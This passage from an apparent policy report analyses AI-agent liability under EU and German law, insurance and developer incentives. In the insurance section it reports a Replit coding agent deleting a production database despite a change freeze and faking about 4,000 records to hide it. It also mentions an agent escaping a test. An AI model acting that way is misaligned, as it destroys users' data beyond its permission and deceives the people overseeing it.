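- The court presumes a defect if the defendant disobeys a disclosure order, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. The recitals tell courts to rely mainly on similar cases, so this helps more with a known failure than with a new one.
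- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if they are excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The rule on excessive difficulty matters most for AI, and the recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity it covers. The family would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but would not have to prove this or explain how the model works. The German government regards the rule as lowering the standard of proof, so that the judge need only find causation likely rather than be fully convinced of it. The Directive does not set a percentage. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and can also dispute that proof is excessively difficult.

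The presumptions cover the link between the defect and the injury or property damage. They do not cover the amount of the damage, because the manufacturer knows no more about that than the victim does. They also do not expressly cover which product was involved. A court might treat identifying the product as part of the causal link when proof is too difficult, but if three agents are equally plausible causes, none of them is the likely cause.

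### The burst pipe with and without these rules

The table uses invented probabilities for the family's lawsuit against the firm. The family does not have to prove whose model was running, because it is suing the firm.

| What the family must prove | Evidence without Articles 9 and 10 | Chance | Evidence with them | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped the heating | Meter readings and an expert's opinion | 70% | The firm's command log | 90% |
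| A defect caused this | An expert who cannot examine the agent | 40% | Test results, similar complaints and a lower standard of proof | 80% |
| The father did not order it | The father's word | 80% | The log of his instructions | 90% |
| **The whole claim (q)** | | **22%** | | **65%** |

The chances multiply if the questions are independent, so several moderate doubts are enough to make a claim likely to fail. In the €100m example, €2m of alignment work prevented €4m of expected harm. If victims in that example had the same chances of winning and received full compensation when they won, the work would save the developer €0.9m in damages without the two articles and €2.6m with them. Since the work costs €2m, the developer would do it only with the articles in place.

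If the firm refuses to disclose its logs, the court presumes a defect. It might also presume the causal link, since frozen pipes are typical of an agent that stops the heating in frost. But the Directive requires an "established" defect for this second presumption and does not specify whether a presumed one is enough. If the firm never kept any logs, it has not disobeyed the court by failing to disclose them. The family would then have to argue that proof is excessively difficult and rely on its expert to show that a defect was likely.

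A successful claim against the firm does not necessarily cost the model developer anything. If the firm seeks reimbursement from the developer, the dispute over who caused the damage starts again between the two companies. The Directive leaves this dispute to national law, and the firm may not be able to use the presumptions. The firm may also have waived its claim in advance. The Directive expressly allows such waivers in favour of small software makers, and the Bundesregierung considers companies free to agree on them anyway. A large developer could put a waiver in its standard terms, which German courts would then review for fairness.

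### Help for claims outside the Directive

Companies cannot use the Directive, and neither can anyone who relies only on negligence. The new right to evidence apparently does not apply even when a victim of a defective product sues under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code. Wagner finds it absurd that German law gives a right to evidence in patent and cartel cases but not to people badly hurt in road accidents. He wants a general right to evidence in all civil cases. Until one exists, a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged must mostly rely on older rules.

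German courts sometimes accept prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*). If a driver hits the car in front, they assume that the driver was inattentive or too close, because that is how such accidents typically happen. The driver can defeat the assumption by showing a serious possibility that something else happened. This works only if there is a typical course of events, so it could help people harmed by a familiar mistake by an AI agent but would hardly help the first victim of a new one.

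Under section 6 of the Environmental Liability Act, if a plant was capable of causing the damage in the circumstances, the court presumes that it did. The court considers what the plant released, the weather, the time and place, and the pattern of damage. Under a similar rule for AI, a court might presume that an agent deleted a company's files if it had access to them, was active at the time and had made similar mistakes before. That would help establish which system acted, where the Directive gives little help.

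The presumption does not apply if the operator shows that the plant ran normally and met its specific legal duties. If the authorities prescribed checks and the operator carried them out without finding a breach, the law presumes compliance. This rewards monitoring, but danger-based liability is meant to cover accidents that happen despite full compliance, and the victims of those accidents have to prove causation in the ordinary way. The presumption also does not apply if something other than a plant could have caused the damage.

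### Several suspects

Two careless hunters fire at the same moment, and one bullet hits a walker, but nobody can tell whose it was. Section 830 of the German Civil Code makes each hunter liable for the whole injury, because each endangered the walker and one of them must have caused the harm. German courts also apply this rule to danger-based liability.

The rule would help if two defective agents, made by different companies, had both sent wrong commands to the family's heating that night. It probably would not help anyone choose between the firm's two model suppliers, since only one of their models handled the task and the other endangered nobody. It also fails if the cause might have been an accident for which nobody is liable, such as a breakdown of the family's own boiler. Both companies could then escape liability.

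The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules written by scholars, would divide the loss according to how likely each possible cause is. If each of the two agents is 35% likely to have caused the flood and the boiler 30%, each company would pay €14,000 and the family would bear the remaining €12,000.

Proportional liability gives developers good incentives. If courts estimate the probabilities correctly, each developer pays over many cases for about as much harm as it causes. Under the usual German standard, a developer that is never more than 35% likely to be responsible pays nothing. The drawback of proportional liability is that a company may pay for harm it did not cause, while a victim with a valid claim recovers only part of the loss. Germany has not adopted proportional liability as a general rule, and the model rules do not bind courts.

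### Making up for claims that fail

If victims can prove only one claim in four, a developer that prevents harm avoids, on average, damages equal to only a quarter of that harm. The textbook solution is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the share of claims that victims can prove. For floods that each cause €40,000 of harm, the firm would pay €160,000 in the one case in four that it loses, which equals the harm from all four.

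Civil-law courts refuse to multiply damages in this way because, as with punitive damages, the award would exceed the victim's loss. They would also struggle to work out q, since they see only the cases that people bring. Making causation easier to prove affects the developer's budget much as a multiplier would. In the burst-pipe example, raising q from 22% to 65% almost triples the expected payment without giving any victim more than they lost.

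Under a lower standard of proof, though, the firm will sometimes pay for a flood that a broken boiler caused. Better training cannot prevent boiler faults, so these payments do not improve alignment, but they do give the firm a reason to keep records showing that its agent was not responsible.

### Whether it pays to keep logs

Good logs can help a developer, but victims can also use them to prove claims against it. Suppose a developer's agents cause €10m of compensable damage a year. If it keeps complete logs, victims can prove 60% of that damage and it pays €6m. If it keeps none, they can prove only 30% and it pays €3m. A disclosure duty that applies only to existing records therefore gives the developer an incentive of €3m a year to keep none.

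The result changes if missing logs count against the developer. If victims without logs could recover 80% of their losses, the developer would pay €8m, and keeping logs would save it €2m a year. In general, logging is worthwhile for the developer only if victims are more likely to win without logs than with them, or if the logs are valuable enough for other purposes.

The Directive achieves this only in part. Under its recitals, a court presumes a defect if a product lacks a logging function that EU or national law requires. The AI Act will require automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and many agents will never count as high-risk. Companies that provide or professionally use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company's identity, so the logs may be gone before the victim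 sues.

If a party destroys a document to keep it from the other side, German procedural law allows the court to accept the other side's account of what the document contained. This rule does not cover a developer that never recorded anything. A more promising precedent is a 1988 case about a reusable lemonade bottle that exploded and injured a child. The Bundesgerichtshof expected the bottler to have an inspection system that reliably established the condition of each bottle. A bottler without one had to prove that the bottle was sound when it left the plant. A court could similarly shift the burden of proof to a developer that has no way of establishing what its agents did, although the ruling concerned inspection rather than record-keeping.

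Logs also matter for alignment. To find out why its agent switched off the heating, a developer needs the instructions, the agent's intermediate steps and the commands it sent. The family's lawyer needs the same records. If liability leads the developer to stop recording them, the developer loses the evidence it would need to correct the model. Some developers will keep logs anyway to find faults, defend themselves or recover money from suppliers. Data protection law gives all developers a legitimate reason to delete some records.

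### Trade secrets and abusive claims

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objects to the new evidence rules on grounds of procedural fairness, in a statement in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut* (2026). Other critics have warned of American-style discovery, in which parties can demand large amounts of material from each other before trial. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, feared that deliberately excessive requests would overburden courts and defendants. It proposed an express ban on using requests to look for irrelevant facts and a duty to describe the requested evidence as precisely as could reasonably be expected.

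The Bundesregierung replied that its bill already excluded such requests, because claimants must make their case plausible and courts may order only what is necessary and proportionate. It expected disclosure to cost companies about €26,000 a year in total. The Bundesrat doubted the assumptions behind the estimate of the courts' costs, including that claimants would request disclosure in only a tenth of cases, since a request carries no disadvantage for them. The government also assured companies that the rules cover only existing evidence and create no new documentation duties. This makes compliance cheaper, but it also lets developers keep fewer records unless another law requires them.

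Trade secrets are a more serious concern for AI developers. A rival could use a claimant to learn how a model was trained. German courts can restrict who sees confidential documents and attends hearings, but at least one person from each side and its lawyers must have access. Wagner wants a procedure in which only the court and neutral experts see the secret material. This limits the claimant's right to respond, but he argues that it also helps claimants enforce their rights. He also argues that EU law leaves Germany free to introduce such a procedure for product liability.

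Such a procedure would suit AI well, because an expert could test the actual version of the model without giving the other side its parameters or training methods. The objection is much weaker for a log of what the agent did in the family's own house, because disclosing it reveals little about how the developer trained the model. That log may be all the family needs.

### Harm that nobody can trace

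Suppose mould appears in 10,000 homes that use the firm's heating agent. A comparison with similar homes suggests that 9,000 of them would have had mould anyway. The agent has therefore damaged about 1,000 homes, but nobody can tell which ones. If repairs cost €2,000 per home, it has done €2m of damage. Yet the chance that it caused any one family's mould is only one in ten. Even the rule on excessive difficulty does not help, because no family can show that the agent is likely to have caused its damage.

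Under the Principles of European Tort Law, each of the 10,000 families would receive a tenth of its loss, or €200, so the firm would pay exactly the €2m of damage it had caused. Hardly anyone would sue alone for €200, but a consumer association could bring the claims together, and the Directive allows others to act for injured people. German law would first have to accept liability in proportion to the probability of causation.

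Other effects give nobody a claim for damages. If thousands of agents from different developers post slightly misleading product reviews, people may gradually stop trusting reviews. Nobody has suffered an injury or damage to property, and no single review caused the loss of trust. A developer therefore saves nothing in damages by training its agents to write honest reviews.

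## Insolvency, liability caps and insurance

A developer held liable for harm caused by its AI agent may still pay less than the victims' full losses, because it lacks the assets or because a statute caps its liability. An insurer may also pay on its behalf, in which case the developer pays a premium that may or may not depend on how safe its models are.

### Damages larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A firm with assets A that causes a larger harm H pays only A, and the victims bear the rest. Under strict liability, the firm therefore takes only as much care as it would if the harm were A. In the formula for the expected bill, w falls from 100% to A/H.

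In the €100m example, €2m of alignment work cut the probability of harm from 10% to 6%. For a start-up with assets of €30m, this lowers the expected damages payment from €3m to €1.8m. The work costs more than the €1.2m it saves, so the start-up does not do it. A company worth €1.5tn saves the full €4m, so it does the work.

Shavell found that insolvency weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. If a court can check the alignment work, any developer with more than €20m in assets would do that work under negligence, whereas only those with more than €50m would under strict liability.

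A firm that might go bankrupt also gets a small discount on precautions, because victims cannot recover money it has already spent on safety. For the start-up, the discount is 6% of €2m, or €120,000. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, traces this point to the economist Randolph Beard and notes that the effect matters less as accidents become rarer. The discount therefore does little to prevent catastrophes.

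A statutory cap limits how much a rich company pays in damages, as insolvency does for a poor one. The table shows the largest share of an award that each developer would pay. The €10m cap is the amount Germany's Road Traffic Act sets for deaths and injuries in an accident with an automated vehicle.

| Harm | Start-up with €30m | Company worth €1.5tn | Either company under a €10m cap |
|---|---|---|---|
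| €10m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| €100m | 30% | 100% | 10% |
| €10bn | 0.3% | 100% | 0.1% |
| €5tn | Almost nothing | 30% | Almost nothing |

Under the cap, the €2m of alignment work would save either company only €0.4m. The revised Directive has no cap, so only the developer's assets limit what it pays.

German caps on strict liability do not limit fault-based claims. If a danger-based AI statute had a €10m cap and an AI system caused €100m of harm, a developer that left out an obvious precaution could still owe the full €100m, while one that the court found careful would owe at most €10m. The statute would therefore keep the full incentive to take precautions that courts can check, but would reduce the incentive to invest in alignment research that courts cannot check to a tenth.

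Contracts can also cap liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. If a business customer compensates an injured third party, this cap limits how much it can recover from OpenAI.

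Trout asks whether the leading developers could pay $20bn, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, but he is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60bn. It is now listed and worth more than a trillion dollars.

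However, market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster that leads to huge claims could also destroy those expectations. A developer worth €1.5tn might be unable to raise €50bn a few days later if its main model has caused a catastrophe and regulators have switched it off.

Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that insolvency is not the main reason large developers do too little about catastrophic risk. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash. He gives more weight to the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. His guess about two executives is weak evidence for this conclusion, but a stronger reason is that the richest developers can already pay for any harm that insurers would cover. Extra cover would therefore hardly raise w, and insurance would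 have to improve their behaviour in some other way.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

A damages claim requires a claimant, a working court and a defendant with assets. The collapse of a state could remove the court, and a disaster that killed everyone would remove all three. A developer that cares only about money therefore expects to pay nothing for such a disaster. Neither stricter liability nor higher damages can change that, because the chance of a successful claim is zero.

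Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a €1tn disaster after which nobody could sue, so the expected harm is €100m. The same flaw has a one-in-twenty chance of first causing a €10m accident. For the developer's expected punitive damages to equal that €100m, a court would have to add €2bn to the damages for the smaller accident.

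Weil would make punitive damages for a smaller accident depend on how far the precautions against it would also have prevented a disaster. Otherwise a developer could add a filter that stops the small accidents and leave the dangerous flaw in the model. Because the developer must also be able to pay, Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance.

American courts would have to change their rules to do this. They usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003, the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits, and the ratio in the example is 200 to one.

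In Germany, the objection is to punitive damages as such. In 1992, the Bundesgerichtshof enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment against a sex offender who had moved to Germany, but refused to enforce the $400,000 in punitive damages because they were contrary to public policy. It reasoned that punishment and deterrence are tasks for the state, and that private claimants should not collect the proceeds. It left room for awards that cover hard-to-prove losses or take away a wrongdoer's profits. Weil's award does neither, because it concerns a disaster that has not happened.

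This refusal matters mainly for German lawsuits and for assets in Germany. A Californian developer would still have to pay a Californian award at home.

The state could instead charge developers for the risk in advance. Trout suggests that governments could sell cover for disasters too large for private insurers, at premiums that depend on the risk. For human extinction, he says, the premium would be a tax, since nobody would be left to receive a payout. If an agency put the chance of a €10tn disaster at one in 10,000 a year, the annual premium would be €1bn. A developer that convinced the agency it had halved the risk would save €500m a year. The scheme avoids the German objection because the money goes to the state, but the agency would have to estimate a probability on which experts disagree widely.

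### The nuclear model

Lawmakers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when a reactor accident could cost far more than any power company owned. They made the operator liable for the damage, required it to arrange cover, and backed that cover with state funds.

In Germany, nuclear operators had to show that they could pay €2.5bn. Insurers provided only about a tenth of this. In 2001, the operators' parent companies agreed to provide the rest jointly, so each would help to pay for an accident at a competitor's plant. If this cover failed, the federal government would pay up to the same amount. The operator's remaining assets were also at risk.

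The United States has had its own version since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. After a major accident, all operators owe an additional premium, as Reddy explains in a newsletter on AI liability. This gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety, and it helped bring about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants.

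According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers also employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and sets premiums partly by an engineering score from those inspections. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that by the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the period estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, although they had very little data.

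The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS objects that the American nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known locations, run by a few companies under a single regulator, whereas businesses that use AI agents are very different. But only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so the objection applies much less to a scheme limited to them.

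Nuclear law shields the reactor's designer from liability, so an exact copy for AI would protect the developer and make the company running the agent liable. To encourage alignment, lawmakers would have to change this part of the model and direct claims to the developer, although the company running the agent would then have less reason to restrict it.

### What insurers need before they can cover a risk

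An insurer can usually cover a risk profitably if:

- it has seen enough similar losses to predict future claims;
- the losses are mostly independent and do not all happen at once;
- it can measure how large a loss is likely to be;
- customers do not become much more careless once they have cover, a problem that economists call moral hazard.

Ordinary mistakes by AI systems are becoming common enough to measure. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against businesses in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use grew much faster, so incidents per use fell by about 80%, although the data are noisy.

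However, past claims are poor predictors of losses from new models. The length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's losses come from much less capable systems. Insurers can partly compensate by testing the current model. Trout points out that provoking failures is far cheaper in an AI system than in a nuclear plant. Such tests, like a court's comparison of two models, work well for frequent failures but badly for very rare ones.

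Independence of losses is the condition for insurability that AI meets least well. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1m to an AI agent's mistake. It expects claims of €100m a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be between €70m and €130m. If all the companies use the same model and a single defect harms them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €10bn in the other. Expected claims are still €100m a year, but the insurer now needs €10bn in reserve. The real market is closer to the second case than insurers would like, because three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments.

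Losses also vary enormously in size. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5bn. Insurers can estimate the cost of repairing a flooded house, but they have no comparable figure for a model that gives false information.

Insurers struggle to limit moral hazard when they cannot see what their customers do. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A developer's alignment work is even harder to observe from outside.

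The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability in October 2025. According to CSIS, AI failed the criteria on the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, though they expect limited private cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50bn and almost none above that. For ordinary business use, they think companies could buy cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on technical standards.

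The report comes from people with an interest in this forecast. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, only Trout necessarily endorses every claim. AIUC did not fund Trout's 2025 article, and he did most of the research for it before joining the company.

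### Who excludes AI and who sells cover

Many older business policies cover AI without mentioning it, because insurers wrote them before companies used chatbots and agents. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. A standard exclusion for generative AI in American general liability policies became available on 1 January 2026, and CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests.

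The companies that filed include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine and W.R. Berkley. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Berkley's proposed wording rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because the claimant alleges that AI was involved.

Other insurers sell AI cover. In June 2026, the British insurer CFC added it to seven products. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has tested itself. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC specialise in AI. These specialist policies typically pay at most $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300m in October 2025, much less than the multibillion-dollar claims against it.

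An insurance exclusion for AI harm can strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in alignment, depending on which developer loses cover. A very rich developer would again bear the whole cost of the harm it causes, whereas a start-up's victims would bear most of the cost themselves.

The exclusions are mostly American, but insurers are also concerned about Germany's new Product Liability Act. In its January 2026 comments on the draft, the German insurers' association (GDV) expected lawsuits to become more frequent, longer and more complex. It also expected significantly higher costs for businesses and insurers, but could not yet say how much higher. It called the Directive's stricter rules excessive, arguing that no data showed that victims lacked protection. Shortly before the Act's start date of 9 December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that businesses'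 existing policies could leave gaps.

GDV also wanted to keep the development-risk defence, which it said helps keep manufacturers insurable. German experience with medicines suggests that insurers can cover manufacturers without it, since drug companies must have cover even for undiscoverable side effects. But their liability is capped, and insurers would probably demand a cap for AI as well. Removing the defence while capping liability might give AI developers an incentive to look for unknown dangers but weaken their incentive to prevent very large losses.

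Neither the revised Directive nor the new German Act requires manufacturers to buy insurance, and a start-up has little reason to buy it voluntarily. In the €100m example, full cover without any alignment work would cost at least €10m, while an uninsured start-up expects to pay victims only €3m.

### How a premium can reward alignment

Suppose the developer in the example has full cover and the insurer adds nothing for its own costs and profit. An insurer that can tell whether the developer has done the alignment work will charge €10m without it and €6m with it, so the developer can spend €2m on the work and save €4m in premiums. If the insurer instead charges everyone €8m, the work saves the developer nothing. An insurer that detects only a quarter of the improvement will offer a discount of €1m, which is less than the work costs.

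Compulsory insurance could solve the start-up's insolvency problem if the premium is based on risk. Without insurance, the alignment work saves the start-up €1.2m. With full cover at a risk-based premium, it saves €4m, because the premium reflects the entire harm. But a flat premium would reduce the saving to zero, so a badly designed requirement could leave the public less safe than no requirement.

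A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, preserves some of the incentive. If the start-up pays the first €20m of any loss, the alignment work saves it €0.8m even under a flat premium. Weil would have insurance pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. That would preserve all of the incentive that exists without insurance, but every large accident would bankrupt a start-up.

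Trout argues that even crude premiums help if they rise with the amount of use. A developer that doubled its number of customers would pay roughly twice as much, and might decide against a risky expansion. But a developer gains nothing by making its model safer unless its premium also depends on how safe the model is.

Insurers can also refuse to cover an agent until it passes certain tests, or reject a claim if the developer switched off a required safeguard. They can send their own auditors, who have a stronger reason to be honest if the insurer pays for their mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument for compulsory insurance and cites the crash-test institute that American car insurers fund.

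An insurer's investigation after a loss may be the most useful tool for alignment. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. An insurer that paid for such a loss could require a full technical report, then test other customers' agents for the same behaviour. American malpractice insurers did something similar for anaesthesia when they pooled their claims files. Doctors used the files to develop safer practices, and those who followed the practices paid 15% to 25% less for cover. Anaesthesia deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and training probably contributed.

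Insurers do not always choose safety, because they pay for liability rather than harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, since a written report could later prove negligence. As a result, the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cite such cases as a reason to expect little from AI insurance.

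Trout accepts the criticism but sees it as an argument for strict liability, since there is no point in hiding carelessness if it is irrelevant. He adds that a dominant insurer under a negligence rule might resist safety research, because better methods would raise the standard all its customers have to meet. Under strict liability, the same insurer would benefit from every accident the research prevented. This is one of the better arguments for combining danger-based liability with insurance. It does not fully extend to product liability, where a safer design can help claimants show that older models are defective. Under either rule, an insurer could still gain by hiding evidence of causation.

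### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

Trout describes two ways to require insurance. In the version he considers worse, many AI businesses must carry about $100m of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers exclude catastrophes from the cover, collect premiums and wait for claims. The largest developers avoid outside scrutiny by using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

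He prefers to require insurance only from a few leading developers and only for specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2bn of cover, without the usual exclusions for events such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of power grids. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself, would not meet the requirement. With so much money at stake on a few customers, the insurer would have to study their models before any claims arose.

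Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell this cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the insured sum for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and hardly any to offer much more than $500m. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

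Trout and two AIUC colleagues, Rune Kvist and Dattani, developed the idea further in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). They argue that courts are too slow and that most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert finding out what went wrong. Under their proposal, a mutual of frontier developers would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for joint research. AIUC could profit if developers adopted the idea, since a new mutual would need standards, audits and people who know how to price AI risk.

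The economic case for joint research is convincing. Suppose a €10m alignment project would save each of five developers €3m in damages. No developer would pay for it alone, but a mutual insurer covering all five would, because it would save €15m.

The mutual would still have to charge each member according to its risk. If the five members shared all claims equally, a developer that spent €2m to prevent €4m of harm would save only €0.8m in claims. Each member would also pay for a fifth of the harm its competitors caused, which would give it a good reason to inspect them. But members might hesitate to show their newest models to competitors. They could also agree on lenient standards that suit them all, and Trout's safeguard against weak oversight, that no single member would control the board, would not prevent this.

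Competition law is another obstacle. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much of antitrust law unless they organise a boycott. The EU let its special exemption for insurers expire in 2017. European members of a mutual would have to show that their joint safety rules benefit consumers and do not restrict competition more than necessary.

Lawmakers could also make developers share responsibility without an insurer. A proposal in Lawfare would make all leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. A summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that the developers might then voluntarily set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Joint liability raises the share of the award victims receive, but a nearly bankrupt developer would still pay no more than it owns. The extra pressure on it would come from competitors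 that did not want to pay its debts.

Five developers cannot spread the cost of a disaster that bankrupts all of them. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance first, then an industry pool, then federal reinsurance. If the federal government provides this reinsurance for free, it subsidises the largest risks, and developers have no financial reason to reduce them.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in more private money. Investors lend money and receive interest, but lose what they lent if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers towards stricter safety standards. A developer with a more dangerous model would have to offer investors more interest, much as it would pay a higher insurance premium.

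All these schemes require someone to price disasters that have never happened. Trout finds that insurers do this fairly well for dangers they have thought about, such as reactor accidents, but badly for those they have not, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. An insurer that had worked through an agent's escape from a test would at least know what to ask a developer about its test environment.

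## What stricter liability did in other industries

Economists have measured how American manufacturers, chemical plants and medical device makers responded when liability became stricter or claims grew larger. Higher liability was associated with more research in some industries, but in others suppliers withdrew or dangerous work moved to companies too small to pay for accidents. None of the studies covers AI, and most measure patents, spills or research budgets, which are rough indicators of safety.

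### Liability costs and research budgets

In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", a view that many lawyers and executives shared. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, tested this view with data on large American manufacturers from the early 1980s. They compared firms' liability costs with their research intensity, which is research spending as a share of sales. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research would have spent 2.3%. Liability raised research intensity at low and moderate costs but lowered it at very high ones.

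The link between liability and research was stronger for research on products than on production methods. Viscusi and Moore think this fits the growing importance of design defects in American law, since a firm needs product research to correct a design. Defects in AI models are almost always design defects, so this part of the result is encouraging for alignment.

The study compares firms in a single period, however, so the causation could be reversed. A firm that does a lot of research launches many untested products, and its insurer may charge more for that reason. Research budgets also include work unrelated to safety. The result is good evidence against Porter's view that liability generally holds back research, but weaker evidence that liability increases safety research. European awards are smaller, so European liability is more likely to encourage research than to discourage it, though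 probably by less than 15%.

A customer's liability can also affect the manufacturer. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) summarise their earlier study of American states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Medical device patents fell significantly after these reforms, probably because doctors who faced fewer claims had less use for devices that prevent injuries. This supports Zech's argument that an operator's liability affects the maker through the market. But a small firm choosing an AI agent usually knows much less about it than doctors and hospitals know about the devices they buy.

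### Suppliers that left the market

In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by the American company Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. These suppliers had warned device makers that testing the implants was not the suppliers' job, but patients sued them anyway. A growing number of suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, even those whose products had caused no trouble.

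Galasso and Luo counted American medical device patents by application date from 1985 to 1995 and compared implants with other devices. They left out jaw and breast implants to see what happened to companies outside the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. The decline began immediately and grew as more suppliers withdrew.

To check whether patents had fallen because patients lost confidence in implants, the study also compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy polymers abroad. American makers' patents still fell significantly relative to those of foreign makers. The suppliers' own polymer research did not decline, because implants made up only a small part of their sales.

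In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from this liability as long as they did not design or make the implants. Implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration, not a measurement of the law's effect. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1bn a year, not counting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

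Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers could also withdraw. They expect this when harm is hard to predict and many of the suppliers' customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A large AI developer that sells model access to medical start-ups fits this description well, and it could drop those customers without losing much revenue.

But DuPont had not designed the jaw implant and could do little to make it safer, so its most effective way to avoid claims was to stop selling. An AI developer, by contrast, can change how its model behaves. The revised Directive's defence for component makers also provides some of the protection that the 1998 exemption did, but it does not protect a developer whose own model is defective.

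A later study by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, examined lawsuits against the device makers themselves. It found that the companies sued introduced fewer new products, as did competitors selling the same type of device. Other types of device were unaffected, and the firms' patenting did not slow. The firms seem to have kept inventing but become more cautious about what they put on the market. Zech predicts the same response to danger-based liability. Patent counts cannot show whether the firms used the extra time to make their products safer.

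### Safety inventions after a radiation scandal

In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The *New York Times* then ran more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation. Scanner makers had to decide whether to put more work into lowering the dose or keep competing on speed and image quality.

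*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares eight patent categories that concern radiation safety with 132 other categories for the same kind of equipment. From 2010 to 2015, the safety categories averaged about 3.4 patent applications each per year, about 110% more than the 1.6 expected if the earlier gap between the two groups had persisted.

Part of this increase may reflect firms moving engineers from other scanner features to safety. The study therefore also compared the safety categories with equipment that emits no radiation and with implants. Most of these comparisons give an increase of 56% to 87%. The strictest, which excludes every firm that worked on both radiation safety and implants, gives 36%. The patent counts are small, and the increase became statistically clear only in 2013.

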